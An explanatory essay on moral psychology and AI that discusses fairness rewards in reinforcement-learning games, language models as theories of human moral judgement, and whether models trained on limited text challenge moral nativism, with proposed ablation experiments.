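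When Zhang and colleagues gave fairness some weight, equal offers rose to nearly 100%. As the weight increased, responders went from mostly demanding half to mostly accepting low offers, and then back to demanding half. The researchers describe the responders at intermediate weights as "forgiving" an occasional low offer. The sums below suggest an explanation that doesn't involve forgiveness. They show what a responder gains in a single round by accepting or refusing an offer of 0.3 when the fairness reward is 0.2.

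| Fairness weight ω | Accept: (1 − ω) × 0.3 | Refuse: ω × 0.2 | What responders mostly learned to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | Half |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Low offer |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.16 | Half |

Refusing earns a fairness reward because both agents then get nothing, which is an equal split. At a fairness weight of 0.5, proposers nearly always offer half anyway, so the responder doesn't need to refuse low offers to get a fair one, and when a low offer arrives by chance, accepting it earns more reward. At 0.8, refusing a low offer earns more. At 0.2, accepting earns more in the short run, but repeatedly refusing can still push a proposer that makes low offers up to half, as it did for agents that considered only money.

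The pattern therefore seems to depend on counting it as fair when both players have nothing. Some people would agree with that and others wouldn't, but few would notice the question until they had to write a formula for fairness. In this way the simulation is a good example of what Gips hoped for, but it is weak evidence about why people forgive.

An agent could also learn about fairness from people's reactions. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022), reward-trained agents played the ultimatum game against a computer model of a human responder and learned to adjust their behaviour to its simulated emotional state. This is a little closer to how children learn, because the feedback comes from the other player. But an agent trained this way could learn to handle irritable people without learning that it owes them anything.

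### Different motives, same behaviour

Other researchers have given agents moral rewards in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Tennant and colleagues discuss several systems whose rewards are based on moral theories such as consequentialism, deontology (the ethics of duty) and virtue ethics.

To see how such rewards work, suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table shows the best choice in a single round for four kinds of agents, each with a different reward.

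| What the agent is rewarded for | If its partner cooperates | If its partner betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Its own points | Betray (5 beats 3) | Betray (1 beats 0) |
| Both players' points added together | Cooperate (6 beats 5) | Cooperate (5 beats 2) |
| Its own points, minus 3 for betraying a cooperator | Cooperate (3 beats 2) | Betray (1 beats 0) |
| Keeping the gap between the scores small | Cooperate (gap of 0 beats 5) | Betray (gap of 0 beats 5) |

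The last two agents make the same choices for different reasons. One avoids betraying a cooperator, while the other aims only for equal scores, which result whether both players cooperate or both betray. Many people also cooperate with those who cooperate and stop when others don't. Watching them play this game can't show which of these motives they have, if either.

A different game could distinguish an agent that wants equal scores from one that has a rule against betrayal. Suppose one player wins 5 points by luck, the other gets nothing, and the winner can throw points away. The first agent would throw away all 5, while the second would keep them. Different processes can always produce similar behaviour, but they usually lead to different behaviour in some situation, and researchers can work out which one more easily when they have built the agents themselves.

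### Language models as theories of people

Language models can read ordinary stories, so researchers have also tried using them to explain human judgement. The first studies used models that are now several generations old, and they matter mainly for their methods.

In 2023 Allen Nie and his colleagues published MoCa, a collection of stories from 24 cognitive science papers. The original experiments varied particular factors, such as whether a harm was a means or a side effect, so Nie's team could compare models with people on each factor as well as on overall agreement. Newer models agreed with people more often than older ones did, but they weighted the factors quite differently from people. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would have concluded that the models were becoming good accounts of human judgement.

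Zhijing Jin and her colleagues instead built a psychological theory into the way they questioned a language model. In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), they asked about cases in which it might be fine to break a rule, such as by jumping a queue. Before judging each case, the model had to answer a series of questions about what the rule was for and who would gain or lose. Its verdicts matched people's better than those of the other models they tested. Joseph Kwon, Joshua Tenenbaum and Sydney Levine relied on the language model even less, using it only to pick out the relevant features of each story. A separate, explicit model used those features to predict what people would say.

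This division of labour is promising. Delphi predicted crowdworkers' verdicts well but gave no reasons for them, so it was a poor explanation of how the crowdworkers had reached them. With an explicit model, researchers can see which features it uses, remove one, and test whether its predictions get worse. But the language model still has to pick out what matters, which Kilov and colleagues found hard for models. If it extracts different features from the ones people notice, the explicit model will use the wrong features too.

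### If a model can learn morality, must a child be born with it?

Language models might also provide an argument against moral nativism.

1. A language model starts training with no moral knowledge.
2. By the end of training it has moral competence.
3. So a learner can acquire moral competence without inborn moral knowledge.
4. So people don't need to be born with any either.

Philosophers and linguists have worked out a similar argument about grammar in much more detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* calls this argument a possibility proof, which shows that a learner could get some knowledge from data but not that children learn it that way.

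The first step is stronger for morality than for grammar. A network starts with random numbers, and before training, Reblitz-Richardson's probes could distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones no better than chance. A grammatical nativist can reply that engineers designed this kind of network for language, with a mechanism that links words far apart in a sentence, but nobody designed it for morality. It could still have a hidden bias, which researchers could look for by training copies on text from invented societies, some of which praise generosity and some theft. If every copy leaned towards generosity, some of that leaning would come from the network rather than the text.

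Most of the problems are in the second step, starting with the amount of language involved. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, while recent large models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 7 million words a year, a child would need around a million years to hear 10 trillion. The small models that Reblitz-Richardson studied learned to separate moral from neutral sentences early in training. But a training step usually covers a million tokens or more, so even the first thousand steps probably used more language than a child would hear in a century.

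The training text also contains many human moral verdicts. It even includes philosophy papers that explain the difference between a means and a side effect, a distinction Mikhail thinks children lack the evidence to learn. A model's success in drawing this distinction therefore doesn't show that a child could learn it without such papers. The difference between a model's evidence and a child's is greater for morality than for grammar, because people discuss morality much more.

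An empiricist can answer, as Prinz does, that children hear plenty of verdicts too. But then the model supports the view that people pass moral knowledge to one another, and that view doesn't explain where the knowledge came from. Some nativists would say that inborn knowledge helped people produce moral talk in the first place. If so, a model that learned from their writing would depend on that inborn knowledge, and couldn't show that nobody needed it.

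Many models are also trained on human ratings, which makes it harder to tell how much they learned from text alone. Base models do not have this extra training, but so far they have been shown only to distinguish between moral concerns. It is still disputed whether even the fully trained models have moral competence.

Competence is also a problem in the argument about grammar. To show that children could learn the rules they use, a model would have to learn those same rules, not just produce similar sentences. The philosopher Gabe Dupre doubts that language models learn them. Text mixes its writers' grammar with their beliefs, aims and slips, and the most efficient way to predict it may not involve separating out the grammar. Writing about morality is at least as mixed. People condemn things to be polite, to win votes or to create a villain in a story, and a model that predicts all this well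 may not contain the rules people use to judge a case.

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist, takes nearly the opposite view about grammar. He argues that language models make so few grammatical errors that we should treat them as the best available theories of language and give up the rules linguists proposed. The same argument about morality is harder to accept, because a theory of moral judgement should also explain why people judge as they do. For example, a machine might give different verdicts in the switch and footbridge cases, as people do, but psychologists would still need to explain why people distinguish them.

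If the second step holds, the third follows, but the fourth doesn't, because a learner with a million years of text may not need something that a child does. Similarly, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that models plausibly undermine the claim that nobody could learn grammar from sentences alone, but that researchers need to control what a model learns from and how before they can say more about children. Language models therefore count against nativists who think that learning morality from evidence is impossible in principle. They don't refute Mikhail's argument, which is mainly about what children can learn from the evidence they get.

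Linguists also ask whether models can learn languages that children can't. If a network could learn a language that forms questions by reversing the word order as easily as it learned English, it would be a poor model of a child. Julie Kallini and her colleagues found that language models had more trouble learning several such artificial languages than learning English, although some linguists think the models learn both equally easily.

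Researchers could test whether neural networks find the same moral rules hard to learn as children do. A moral code might, for example, allow hitting only when an even number of people are watching. Children would presumably find this much harder to learn than a ban on hitting. If networks did too, a general preference for simple patterns could explain children's difficulty without any inborn moral knowledge.

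### Raising a model on a child's share of words

Linguists have begun to train models on more realistic amounts of language. In the BabyLM challenge, teams see how much grammar a model can learn from 10 million or 100 million words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the results so far encourage both nativists about grammar and their opponents. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests training models on speech like that which children hear, and argues that if such models generalised as children do, this would be a considerable challenge to nativism.

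*Mini Minds* (2023) may come closest to showing what a model can learn about morality from childhood speech. It tested two small models, Bebeshka and Zlata, on moral questions about justice, virtue, duty, pleasantness and common sense. They generally did better than the small models used for comparison, and did best on virtue. But Bebeshka first trained on labelled examples from each of the moral tasks, and Zlata received a few examples with each question, so neither result shows what a model would learn from childhood speech alone.

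A more informative experiment would borrow a method linguists call ablation, in which researchers remove one kind of evidence and test whether the model still learns. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every example of an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from a model's training text. The model still learned to prefer the construction to incorrect versions, partly from related phrases such as "a few days".

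For morality, researchers could start with about 28 million words of speech and stories, the most that a four-year-old is likely to have heard, and train four copies of a network:

| Copy | What the researchers remove |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No verdicts | Blame, praise, and talk of rules or of right and wrong |
| No verdicts or reactions | The same, plus crying, anger and apologies |
| Control | An equal amount of talk about something else, such as food |

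They would replace whatever they removed with neutral speech, so that every copy got the same amount of speech. None of the copies would be trained on human ratings. The test cases would be new and would come in pairs that differ in one respect. For example, in one case a boy knocks over his sister's tower to make her cry, and in the other he knocks it over while reaching for the ball behind it, knowing that she will cry.

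Filtering the text would be difficult because words like "thief", "bully" and "spoilt" express moral judgments, and a story can make it obvious who is in the wrong without such words. If the filtering worked, the second and third copies would have no word for "wrong", so the researchers couldn't ask them directly about the towers. They could instead teach all four copies an invented word from a few examples of wrong acts, and see which new acts each copy applied it to.

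If the copy without verdicts extended the word much as children do, it would be hard to maintain that children need either inborn moral knowledge or a lot of moral instruction to draw these distinctions. If only the full copy and the control succeeded, that would suggest that a text learner needs other people's verdicts, and researchers would then need to find out whether children hear enough of them. If all four failed, the result would show little, because children also see faces, hear angry voices and get hit themselves.

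Video could supply some of what is missing. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and his colleagues trained a network on recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals over about a year and a half. The network learned to match words such as "ball" to pictures about as well as a leading image classifier trained on far more data. Recordings like these also capture a girl's howl when her tower falls and the tone in which someone then says her brother's name.

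Even a model that successfully copies human moral judgment might have learned it differently from a child, and its mistakes could help show whether it did. *Mini Minds* compares the order in which models learn words with the ages at which American children learn them, and researchers could do the same for moral distinctions. Children probably learn to tell deliberate harms from accidents before they learn to separate intended harms from foreseen ones. If a model learned these distinctions in the opposite order, it would be a doubtful guide to how children learn either one.
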